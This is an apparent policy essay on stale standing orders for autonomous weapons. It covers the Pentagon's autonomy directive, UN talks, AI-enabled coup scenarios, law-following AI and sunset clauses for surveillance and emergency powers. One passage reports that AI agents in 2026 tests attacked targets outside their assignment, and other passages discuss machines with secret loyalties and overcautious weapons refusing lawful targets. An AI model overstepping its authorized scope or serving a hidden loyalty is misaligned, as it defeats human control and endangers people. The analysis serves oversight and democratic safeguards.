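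Some weapons have a physical limit that partly makes up for this. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, eventually runs out of fuel, so someone has to launch another to continue the attack. A gun that draws power from a ship, or a robot that recharges itself, has no such limit. A landmine also has none unless its makers add a self-destruct timer, and the directive does not apply to mines.

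Asking an operator also has a weakness, because it leaves renewal to someone in the same chain of command that gave the order. The request can still help, because it makes a person look at the target again. But an operator who receives the same request every night will probably start approving it by habit, as presidents have done with old emergencies.

The directive's rules on approving weapons come closer to restricting carry-over. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Commanders must also keep their use of each weapon consistent with its approval. Moving the depot robots to an American city would change their environment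 and probably their mission, so an officer who wanted to comply would have to ask for approval first.

This check has several gaps:

- The officials approve a type of weapon, not the orders that commanders later give it, and their approval has no expiry date.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. A Phalanx would normally qualify.
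- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.
- The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it doesn't apply to the CIA, and it doesn't apply to police forces or the Department of Homeland Security either.

The Pentagon also requires that people be able to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A robot that still guards the depot as instructed years after the war is behaving as intended, and the officer now in command may be glad to have it there. Most of the directive's safeguards deal with machines that malfunction, are hacked or hit the wrong target, so they don't cover a machine that correctly carries out an obsolete order.

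### A directive under revision

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon amended it in May 2017, according to a note on *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), and replaced it in January 2023.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The deadline fell on September 3, so the 2023 text may already have been replaced. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to warn about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would manage them if a revision shortened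 testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon will have to reconsider its general rules on autonomous weapons every year, but it has no matching duty to reconsider the orders those weapons are following. An officer could comply with every new edition of the directive without ever looking at the depot again.

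### What the Red Cross and the UN have proposed

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In 2021 it recommended limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people could exercise judgment over each specific attack. The ban on targeting people would rule out the depot robots, whatever the age of their orders. The Phalanx would probably fall under the restrictions.

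Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. "Operation" is broader than the Pentagon's "engagement". If it means the whole time a weapon is switched on, the limit would end the guard duty at the depot as well as each exchange of fire. But the group set no maximum duration and did not forbid commanders from starting a new period when the old one ends.

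By late 2026 the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva for five days and ended early on November 21. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters. The conference decides by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked it.

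The countries agreed on two more years of work, during which the experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding law and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

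Even a strong protocol might not cover a government's use of armed machines against its own people. In 2001 the parties extended the 1980 convention to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and similar internal disturbances. The convention's time limits would therefore probably not apply if a government ordered armed machines to guard its capital in peacetime.

### Soldiers and machines under an old order

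Soldiers sometimes follow orders long after the orders stop making sense. In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders not to surrender. He took the leaflets announcing Japan's defeat for an enemy trick and kept fighting until March 1974, when his former commander came to the island and read him an order to stop. By then he and his companions had killed as many as thirty islanders.

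Onoda became famous because his behavior was so rare; millions of other Japanese soldiers laid down their arms in 1945. When people carry out an order, they get repeated occasions to ask whether it still makes sense. Most soldiers read the news, talk to the people they guard and wonder when they can go home. Units rotate, and a newly arrived sergeant asks what the post is for. Enlistments end. Governments have to pay soldiers and explain to their families why they are away, and a deployment like the one in Washington needs state governors to keep sending troops. Some of the people involved can also complain to an officer, a reporter or a member of Congress. None of this guarantees that a deployment will end, as the Washington mission shows.

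Robots give a government far fewer occasions to reconsider a standing order than soldiers do. They need electricity and spare parts, but they don't need leave, discharge or an explanation of their orders. Voters press their government to bring troops home after a war, but few would campaign to bring robots back from a depot. If the robots cost little to run, leaving them switched on may be the easiest choice for everyone in charge.

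Copying old settings files makes the problem worse. A technician who needs settings for a new site will probably start from an old file, because somebody has already tested it. That file may contain a target class that a commander chose for a different country and enemy. Training a new unit of soldiers takes months, and instructors have to explain the rules to them, but someone can load a file into a thousand machines in an afternoon without reading it.

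Better sensors may not solve this. Onoda received accurate news that the war was over, but rejected it because it had not reached him through his chain of command. Designers have good reason to make weapons ignore such news too, since an enemy could otherwise disarm them with a forged announcement of peace. A machine protected against such forgeries would therefore keep following its order even while newspapers, crowds and foreign governments all reported that the war was over.

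A more capable machine might receive its order in ordinary language, along with the order's purpose, and judge for itself what the order permits. Tests in 2026 give reasons for caution, though they involved AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on computers) and not weapons. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in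 UK government tests* (2026). The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. Because the safeguards were off, these figures don't measure how often the public version would do this, and they can't be converted into a failure rate for armed robots. They are still a reason not to assume that an agent will respect a limit merely because its instructions include one.

### Why machine orders may be easier to end

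Orders given to machines can also be easier to find and cancel than orders given to soldiers. An army can't search its soldiers' memories for obsolete instructions, and a written order may survive in a binder at an outpost long after headquarters has lost its copy. To cancel Onoda's order, his commander had to travel to Lubang. A machine's order is stored as data, so if the army keeps a central register, an officer could list every machine whose order is more than a year old, see who approved it, and cancel all of those orders at once.

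In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would require some of the necessary equipment. Autonomous weapons would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and include some means for people to intervene or terminate, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. These records would help an investigator find out why a robot fired, but they would not necessarily include who gave the standing order, for what purpose, or when anyone last reviewed it.

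The House passed a less specific version in July. The full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't enact a compromise before January 3, 2027.

A cancellation also works only on machines that receive it. Robots that keep operating after losing contact would miss it, as would any missing from the army's register. An army that buys from several manufacturers may need a separate system for cancelling orders to each one's machines. The Pentagon already requires proof that autonomous weapons can be reprogrammed quickly, so that people can correct unintended behavior. Quick reprogramming would help officers withdraw an old order, but it would equally help them give the machines a new purpose.

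Under the June memorandum, security agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible precaution because a manufacturer with a secret off switch could disarm an army in the middle of a war. It also means the manufacturer can't end an old order that the people in command want to continue.

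## How could a standing order be carried over into a seizure of power?

To seize a state, plotters need a fairly small number of people to obey them and hold the parliament and the ministries. They also need everyone else with weapons, a much larger number, to stay out of the way.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions, each usually several hundred soldiers, have sometimes been enough because the plotters kept the rest of the army from stepping in. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, which the paper attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation probably matters as much as the loyalty, since an officer who thinks everyone else will refuse has little reason to join.

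### Six hours in Seoul

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the first time a president had done so since 1980. He accused the opposition parties, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so the outcome depended on whether at least 151 of its 300 members could reach the chamber and vote.

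Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* and Lee (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the declaration at 10:23 p.m., while other accounts put it a few minutes later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 10:45 p.m. | Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, says he will stop it |
| The next two hours | Police block the Assembly grounds, soldiers land by helicopter, a crowd gathers, and lawmakers climb the walls to get in |
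| By 1:00 a.m. | The 190 lawmakers present vote unanimously to lift martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon withdraws the declaration |

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The court found that he telephoned the national police chief six times and told army commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough lawmakers had arrived to vote (Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025, unofficial translation). It also found that the defense minister had a commander trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders.

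Soldiers got into the main building, some through broken windows, but the vote went ahead. The court concluded that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) also lists the troops' "hesitant, lukewarm response" among the reasons the attempt failed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, soldiers avoided violence against civilians and backed down when legislators told them about the vote. At least one young soldier bowed in apology as he left.

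Nobody has measured how much this reluctance mattered compared with the other causes of Yoon's failure. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to citizens, some of whom stood in front of armored vehicles. GIGA, a German research institute, points to a delay in mobilizing the troops, which could have come from poor planning as easily as from reluctance. Soldiers also don't always hold back. Under the previous martial law, in May 1980, South Korean troops killed protesters in the city of Gwangju. Still, in 2024 soldiers inside the building did not carry out Yoon's explicit order to remove the lawmakers, and at least some of them were probably unwilling to.

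### Replacing the people who might refuse

A leader has to earn the loyalty of soldiers and officials and can lose it. Forethought researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines could do the same work, someone could build them to obey one person, who would no longer need to persuade anybody. A few battalions' worth of machines could be enough for a coup, even if the rest of the army were not automated.

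The paper also warns about machines with secret loyalties, for example to the head of the company that built them, and about leaders who keep the most capable AI to themselves. Open loyalty to a head of state is the danger most relevant to standing orders, because the leader starts with lawful powers.

According to the report, democracies are unlikely to build machines like that by default, because there will be pressure to make military AI follow the law. But a president, as commander in chief, has a respectable reason to insist that military machines obey him. Designers will also struggle to specify what a machine should do when an order conflicts with the law, or when a court and a president disagree about what the law is. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under threat of war trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A government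 in a crisis may also deploy machines quickly and leave such questions for later. Congress and presidents wrote several of their broadest authorizations in a similar hurry.

Nobody has ever carried out a coup this way, but that is weak evidence of safety because no government has yet had machines that could replace its soldiers. The report concerns AI far more capable than anything available when it appeared in April 2025. Its claim that coups need cooperation rests on a long historical record, but its claims that machines will be able to replace soldiers and that somebody will build them to obey one leader are forecasts. The report calls the risk "alarmingly high", but there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

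### A guard fleet after the threat has passed

An old order could contribute to a seizure of power. Suppose a foreign power threatens sabotage inside the United States, and Congress authorizes the president to deploy 3,000 armed robots as guards.

| Part of the grant | What Congress writes |
|---|---|
| Who may act | The president, through a fleet headquarters |
| Against whom | "Hostile persons", as the Pentagon defines them |
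| Where | The borders and federal buildings |
| For what purpose | To protect these places during the foreign threat |
| Until when | Until the president determines that the threat has ended |
| Who may renew or revoke | Nobody needs to renew it; Congress can repeal it by passing a law, which the president can veto |

Two years later the countries make peace. The president never gets around to determining that the threat has ended, so the authorization remains valid even though it no longer serves its purpose. Few people mind, because the robots are cheap and have caused no trouble.

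A standing order could be used in a new place. For example, the headquarters could move a thousand robots from the border to Washington without new approval from Congress, because Congress already allowed the fleet to guard any federal building. On paper, only a deployment list would change. The Pentagon carried the June 2025 troop memorandum over from Los Angeles to Portland in much the same way.

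Anyone in the city could notice a thousand robots, and members of Congress could hold hearings or try to cut off the money. But very few people could refuse to take part, mainly the officer who signs the transfer and the technicians who load the new boundaries into the robots. Unlike the Guard mission in Washington, this one needs no help from state governors, because the federal government owns the robots.

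Officials could use a standing order to help seize power by widening its definition of a target. Suppose the Pentagon first defines a "hostile person" as an armed saboteur. After demonstrators block the door of a courthouse, an official proposes adding anyone who obstructs a protected building. This changes one definition in rules that the public may never see. Pentagon lawyers would have to approve the change, and if it were substantial, the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons could also require a new review by senior officials, but all of these lawyers and officials work for the president.

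Outsiders could not tell that the order was being used for a new purpose, because the robots would look the same as before. An injured demonstrator could sue, but only afterward. Lawyers are best placed to refuse, and they sometimes do, as the Pentagon's general counsel did at first over al-Shabaab.

A standing order can be used for a new purpose without any change to its wording. Robots that guard the Capitol, for example, have to control who goes in. Suppose the president loses an election, disputes the result, and has the building closed for "security reasons" on the day Congress meets to count the electoral votes. The robots are in the same place and are still keeping people out of a building they were ordered to protect, and nobody outside the chain of command has to approve the closure.

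Members of Congress would notice that the order was being used to keep them out only when they reached the door, which is very late. In Seoul, the police and soldiers at the scene could still refuse at that point. If robots took their place, only the few people at headquarters who pass on the instruction could refuse.

People can also carry over a guard duty in this way. GIGA recounts that after the Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, 2024, hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents, whose job was to protect the president, guarded him in his residence and kept the authorities from carrying out a detention warrant until January 15.

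The Constitution ends a president's term at noon on January 20, but Congress set no expiry date for the fleet's standing order. The robots may identify their commander only by the credentials that headquarters uses. If so, a former president or an officer loyal to him who keeps control of headquarters can go on commanding the robots without changing any document.

The new president would have every right to command the fleet, and the whole country would notice that he was not in command. But he would need the headquarters staff to hand over control. They could refuse to serve the former president, but they may be the only people whose cooperation the former president still needs, and a few dozen people are easier to select for loyalty, or to replace, than several battalions of soldiers.

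Changes of target and purpose seem the most dangerous of the four, because outsiders are the least likely to see them in advance.

### Why not just issue a new order?

A president who commands the fleet could order it to close the Capitol even if Congress had repealed the old authorization. An outdated authorization would still help him in several ways, but how much depends on whether he tries to seize power in one night or over several years.

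In a sudden seizure, a leader uses force or the threat of it to take control within hours or days, as Yoon tried to do. In slow entrenchment, which political scientists usually call backsliding, a leader works inside the political system and removes the checks on his power one at a time. Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt stayed in power this way, using a state of emergency that lasted thirty years. Forethought treats the two separately but notes that backsliding can end in a coup by the leader himself.

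A president who relies on an old authorization doesn't have to announce anything or issue a new order that someone could refuse or review. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* dates the planning of Yoon's martial law to as early as October 2023, but more than a year later he still had to declare it publicly. The leader of his own party objected 22 minutes after he did, and the Assembly had a specific declaration to vote down. Similarly, Judge Breyer could review the Los Angeles deployment in December 2025 because the defense secretary had issued new orders to extend it.

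This helps most with slow entrenchment. The president could add buildings and widen definitions for years without making a decision large enough to set off street protests. It helps much less in a sudden seizure, because everyone can see what is happening when lawmakers are shut out of their building. Even then, his opponents might lose time working out whether the security alert was real, and that delay could be enough. The whole contest for the Assembly in Seoul lasted little more than two and a half hours.

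An old authorization also gives legal cover. Three thousand robots can't defeat the US armed forces, and judges could order the president to withdraw them, but these checks work only if soldiers and judges act. An officer deciding whether to intervene will want to know whether the president is breaking the law, and this president could point to an act of Congress that is still in force. He could even cite it as the express permission that the Posse Comitatus Act requires. With a new order, he would have to find that permission elsewhere.

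Yoon had much weaker legal cover. According to the Korea Pro translation, the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned his proclamation, and the court found no crisis that could have justified it. Even so, some soldiers followed his orders at first. Whether hesitation favors democracy also depends on which soldiers hesitate. In Seoul it protected the lawmakers because the hesitant soldiers were the ones sent to remove them. If robots held the parliament's doors, the only soldiers left to hesitate would be those who might come to rescue the lawmakers, and every hour they spent consulting lawyers would help the president.

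Courts are slow compared with a coup. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled 111 days after the Assembly impeached Yoon, which was fast enough only because martial law had already failed. Judges also need people to enforce their rulings, and Yoon's guards held off an arrest warrant for weeks. A gradual seizure of power gives judges more time, but the old authorization makes their task harder. American courts have let Congress and the president decide when an armed conflict ends, so they might never rule on a claim that the foreign threat was over. Meanwhile, government lawyers could cite each earlier use of the fleet to justify the next, as they did with earlier uses of force under the 2001 AUMF.

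Finally, an old order can mean that the force is already in place, which matters most in a sudden seizure. According to GIGA, the delay in mobilizing troops gave South Korean lawmakers time to get inside the National Assembly. Robots already stationed at the doors would not need to be mobilized, and nobody would be warned by seeing them arrive.

But this advantage doesn't depend entirely on the order being stale, because the president could also have misused the robots during the two years of real danger, when they stood at the same doors. Ending the order once the danger had passed would have shortened the period of risk. A president who later wanted the robots back would have had to bring them in publicly, without a foreign threat to explain it. The robots' position matters less in slow entrenchment, although people who pass armed robots at the courthouse every day may stop asking why they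 are there.

A leader whose machines obey every command could seize power without an old authorization. Having one would help him somewhat in a sudden seizure, by adding surprise and creating some doubt among his opponents, and would help considerably more in a gradual one.

### Would a law-following machine refuse?

The most direct remedy would be to build machines that won't break the law for anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for within the limits of the law. It would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper's term for agents without these limits is "AI henchmen".

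Like Forethought, they start from the point that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to go along. They add that fear of prison or a lawsuit keeps many officials from breaking the law. A machine has no such fear, so its designers would have to build the restraint in. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025. They disagreed about many things, but few contested that liability would deter a government's machines less than it deters its human staff, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

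A guard fleet designed to follow the law would probably prevent the worst abuses in the invented case, if the design worked reliably. It would refuse to shoot peaceful demonstrators and would stop obeying the outgoing president at noon on January 20. It would also let members of Congress into the Capitol, provided it could tell an unlawful closure from a real alert. The orders it refused would be illegal however recent the authorization was. Law-following is therefore a good answer to the fear of a sudden seizure, and Forethought also recommends training AI systems to follow the law.

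The design offers much less protection in the years leading up to such a seizure. Suppose that three years after the peace agreement, the robots outside a courthouse are told to stay there and record everyone who comes within a hundred yards. A law-following robot would check whether it has a valid order. The act is still in force, and the president has not determined that the threat is over. Unless some other law forbids the recording, the robot has no reason to refuse.

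A machine that considered the act's purpose as well as its wording might conclude that the authority ended when the foreign threat did. The workshop left open whether a law-following AI should be "a textualist or a purposivist." *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also asks, without settling it, how to get AI systems to obey both the letter and the spirit of the law. In this case, even considering the act's purpose may not help, because Congress left it to the president to decide when the threat had ended, and a machine that decided for itself would be overruling him.

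Armies would also have reason to dislike a robot guard that could conclude by itself that a war was over. The workshop report warns that an overcautious autonomous weapon could refuse to engage a lawful target and so endanger the soldiers who depend on it. The guard might do the same if it reached that conclusion while soldiers still needed its protection.

Another approach is to have the machine predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues see the appeal, because it ties the machine to a human authority, but the main problem they identify is that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. Stale authorizations often raise questions that courts never settle. For many of the challenges in the AUMF cases, the correct prediction would have been that judges would dismiss them without deciding whether the law covered a new enemy. An action can be illegal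 even if no court will stop it, but a machine that relies on predicted judgments has no other basis for determining whether it is legal.

The president could also tell the machines what the law means, because his legal interpretations, usually issued through the Office of Legal Counsel, bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require machines to reject such an interpretation without intruding on his authority, but leave the question unanswered.

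Both answers create problems. If the machines must accept his reading, they obey him in every doubtful case, and old, vague authorizations produce many doubtful cases. If they may reject it, the power to interpret the law passes to whoever trains them or to the judges they follow. The same article warns about a system in which a single district judge could change how every such machine reads the law.

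An old authorization may be more useful to a usurper if the machines follow the law than if they obey him in everything. When machines check for legal authority, he needs a statute to cite, and a broad authorization that Congress forgot to repeal may be the best he has. A government that builds law-following machines therefore has more reason to repeal its stale authorizations.

Forethought suggests some further limits that rely less on the machine's reading of the law:

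- AI systems should, if possible, follow only orders that match the official purpose of the institution they serve. This could catch the closing of the Capitol, but only if someone had recorded the purpose precisely. "Protecting federal buildings" would fit the abuse as well as the original mission.
- Fully autonomous weapons might never fire on citizens at home. The authors call this idea more speculative. It would have prevented much of the danger in the invented case, but Congress would have had to accept the limit at the start, when it was worried about saboteurs.
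- Different officers should command different groups of machines, or several people should have to approve orders to a large group. Any of them could then refuse.

Divided command comes closest to restoring the protection the Assembly had in Seoul, because the president would again have to persuade people who might refuse. It would work best against outrageous orders. It would work less well against routine ones, because an officer told to keep guarding a courthouse has little reason to refuse.

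An end date in the act would make the routine case much simpler. Once the date had passed without a renewal, guarding the courthouse under that act would be unlawful, and both the officer and the robot could confirm this by checking the date.

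## What has happened when powers were given an expiry date?

An end date in the guard fleet's authorization would have helped only if someone had then declined to renew it. Whether anyone declines depends largely on five choices in the drafting of an expiry rule: how long the power lasts, what happens if nobody acts, who can renew it, what majority they need, and what evidence the holder of the power must give them before they decide.

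An expiry rule that is sound in one respect can be worthless because of a flaw in another. Egypt's state of emergency had to be renewed at short intervals by a separate body, but the president's party controlled that body. American presidents renew their own national emergencies, and the administration moved its own end dates for the National Guard deployment in Washington. The four laws below all had an end date and let a legislature decide whether to renew them.

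| Law | Interval | Default | Majority to renew | Evidence from the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot Act, surveillance provisions | Weeks to four years | Ends, except in open investigations | Simple majority; in practice 60 of 100 in the Senate | Reports, many of them secret |
| US Section 702 surveillance | Two to six years, then weeks | Ends, but orders already issued run on | Same | Statistics and court opinions, some late |
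| French state of emergency, 2015–17 | Two to seven months | Ends | Simple majority | Account of the measures taken |
| German Enabling Act, 1933 | Four years | Ends | Two thirds | None |

### The Patriot Act and a leak

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after September 11, 2001, and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. At the first full renewal, in March 2006, it made fourteen permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of the two allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to the next, and the other, Section 215, let investigators get a court order for a company's records.

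Officials secretly used Section 215 to collect records of a large share of phone calls in the United States, showing who called whom and for how long. In May 2011 Congress renewed the section by 250 votes to 153 in the House and 72 to 23 in the Senate, although the public and many members did not know about the program. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, knew about it but could not describe it because it was classified. He warned that Americans would be stunned when they learned how their government interpreted the law.

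Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the program in June 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in May 2015, the House voted 338 to 88 for a bill to end bulk collection. Senate leaders wanted to keep the program but lacked the votes, and Section 215 lapsed at midnight on May 31, together with the wiretap provision and a third power that covered suspects with no known link to a foreign group. Two days later the Senate passed the House bill by 67 to 32. The bill restored all three powers until December 2019 but ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. Investigators then had to ask phone companies for records connected to a specific search term.

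Section 215's expiry rules had the same interval, default, renewer and required majority in 2011 and 2015. Congress decided differently in 2015 mainly because it had better evidence, which came from a leak and not from the reports the law required from the government. The deadline still mattered, because if Section 215 had been permanent, the program's defenders could have kept it by blocking every bill. They might have lost it anyway, since a federal appeals court had ruled in early May 2015 that the section did not authorize bulk collection.

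The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, and the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal that year.

### Section 702: the law lapsed and the collection went on

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. The section has had an expiry date since Congress passed it in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The latest expiry date was in April 2026.

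| 2026 | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Passed a stopgap after five-year and 18-month renewals had failed | Extended to April 30 |
| April 29 | House passed a three-year renewal, 235–191 | No agreement with the Senate |
| April 30 | House passed the Senate's second stopgap, 261–111 | Extended to June 12 |
| June 5 | Senate voted 47–52 on taking up the House's renewal | Rejected |
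| June 11 | House voted 198–218 on another short extension | Rejected; the law lapsed the next day |

The long dispute was about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Instead of a warrant, the House's April bill required approval by government attorneys and a written reason for each search, and it set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Republican leaders had also added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win votes, and the Senate would not accept it.

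Then, in early June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years refused to renew it. Rep. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Pulte's possible access to the data "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", as quoted in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Nineteen Republicans also voted against the June 11 extension, some over privacy.

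Democrats could block a renewal in the Senate because a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. That requirement comes from the Senate's ordinary rules, not from a decision by Congress to set a higher threshold for renewing surveillance powers.

A permanent power passes automatically to whoever takes office next, as the 1957 authorization for the Middle East passed to twelve presidents. The June deadline gave Congress an occasion to consider whether it trusted Pulte with the expiring power. Such a deadline is useful protection against a power passing unreviewed to a new commander, though it worked here only because Pulte's appointment happened to come a few days before the deadline.

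The lapse had little immediate effect on the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under a transition clause in the 2008 law, court orders and the instructions already given to companies stay in force until their own expiry dates. On March 17, a special intelligence court had approved another year of collection, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

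That nine-month tail made it easier for members to vote no, because they didn't have to fear losing intelligence overnight. It also removed much of the pressure to decide. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no apparent rush to act. The same clause would do more harm in an authorization to use force, because armed robots could stay on guard for most of a year after it expired, even though a few weeks would probably be enough to withdraw them.

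Once the tail ends, the government will generally need a court order for each target, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A president could then claim his own authority in place of the expired statute, much as presidents have relied on Article II for military strikes.

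Congress also lacked the intelligence court's March opinion, an important piece of evidence. It reportedly found that analysts had used search filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. Officials had until September 13 to publish the opinion or a summary. On October 26 Wyden and another Democratic senator complained that it was still secret and suggested that the administration hoped to win a renewal before releasing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The administration faced no penalty for missing the deadline. A stricter rule could bar any vote on renewal until the holder of the power has made the disclosures required of it.

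Earlier deadlines did produce changes. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote stricter FBI approval procedures into law. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law can't explain the whole fall, because part of it came in 2023. Officials may have tightened their practices before the renewal because they knew they would soon need votes, but the figures don't show whether this or something else caused the earlier drop.

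In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 were trying to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes wanted Congress to act before January because he expected the incoming Democratic majority to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected that attaching the renewal to the defense bill would prevent a proper debate and vote. Members who opposed the surveillance could vote against it only by voting against the whole defense bill. Members face the same difficulty when they vote on money for a war. As of November 18, the negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

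### France: six renewals and an ordinary law

On November 13, 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. Police could then search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Under a French law of 1955, such an emergency ends after twelve days unless parliament extends it by a law with an end date. Parliament extended this one six times.

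| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Extended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551 | 6 | February 2016 |
| February 2016 | 212 | 31 | May 2016 |
| May 2016 | 46 | 20 | July 2016 |
| July 2016 | 489 | 26 | January 2017 |
| December 2016 | 288 | 32 | July 2017 |
| July 2017 | 137 | 13 | November 1, 2017 |

In May 2016, fewer than one in eight of the 577 deputies in France's National Assembly voted on extending the state of emergency. Opposition to the extensions never came near a majority, and the government's coalition controlled the chamber throughout.

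The emergency once came close to expiring on schedule. On the morning of July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a holiday crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Hollande asked for another extension instead. His decision is understandable, but the attack happened while the emergency was in force, which was some reason to doubt how much the extra powers protected people.

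Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the Paris climate conference in late 2015, they put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. France's highest administrative court accepted this, reasoning that protests could have drawn police away from the terrorist threat.

Under French law, an extension of a state of emergency lapses fifteen days after the government resigns, which guards against the powers passing automatically to a new holder. When Prime Minister Manuel Valls resigned in December 2016 to run for president, the emergency would have ended within weeks, so parliament voted to extend it again. The same law suspended the fifteen-day rule for the 2017 elections, when France was about to change its president.

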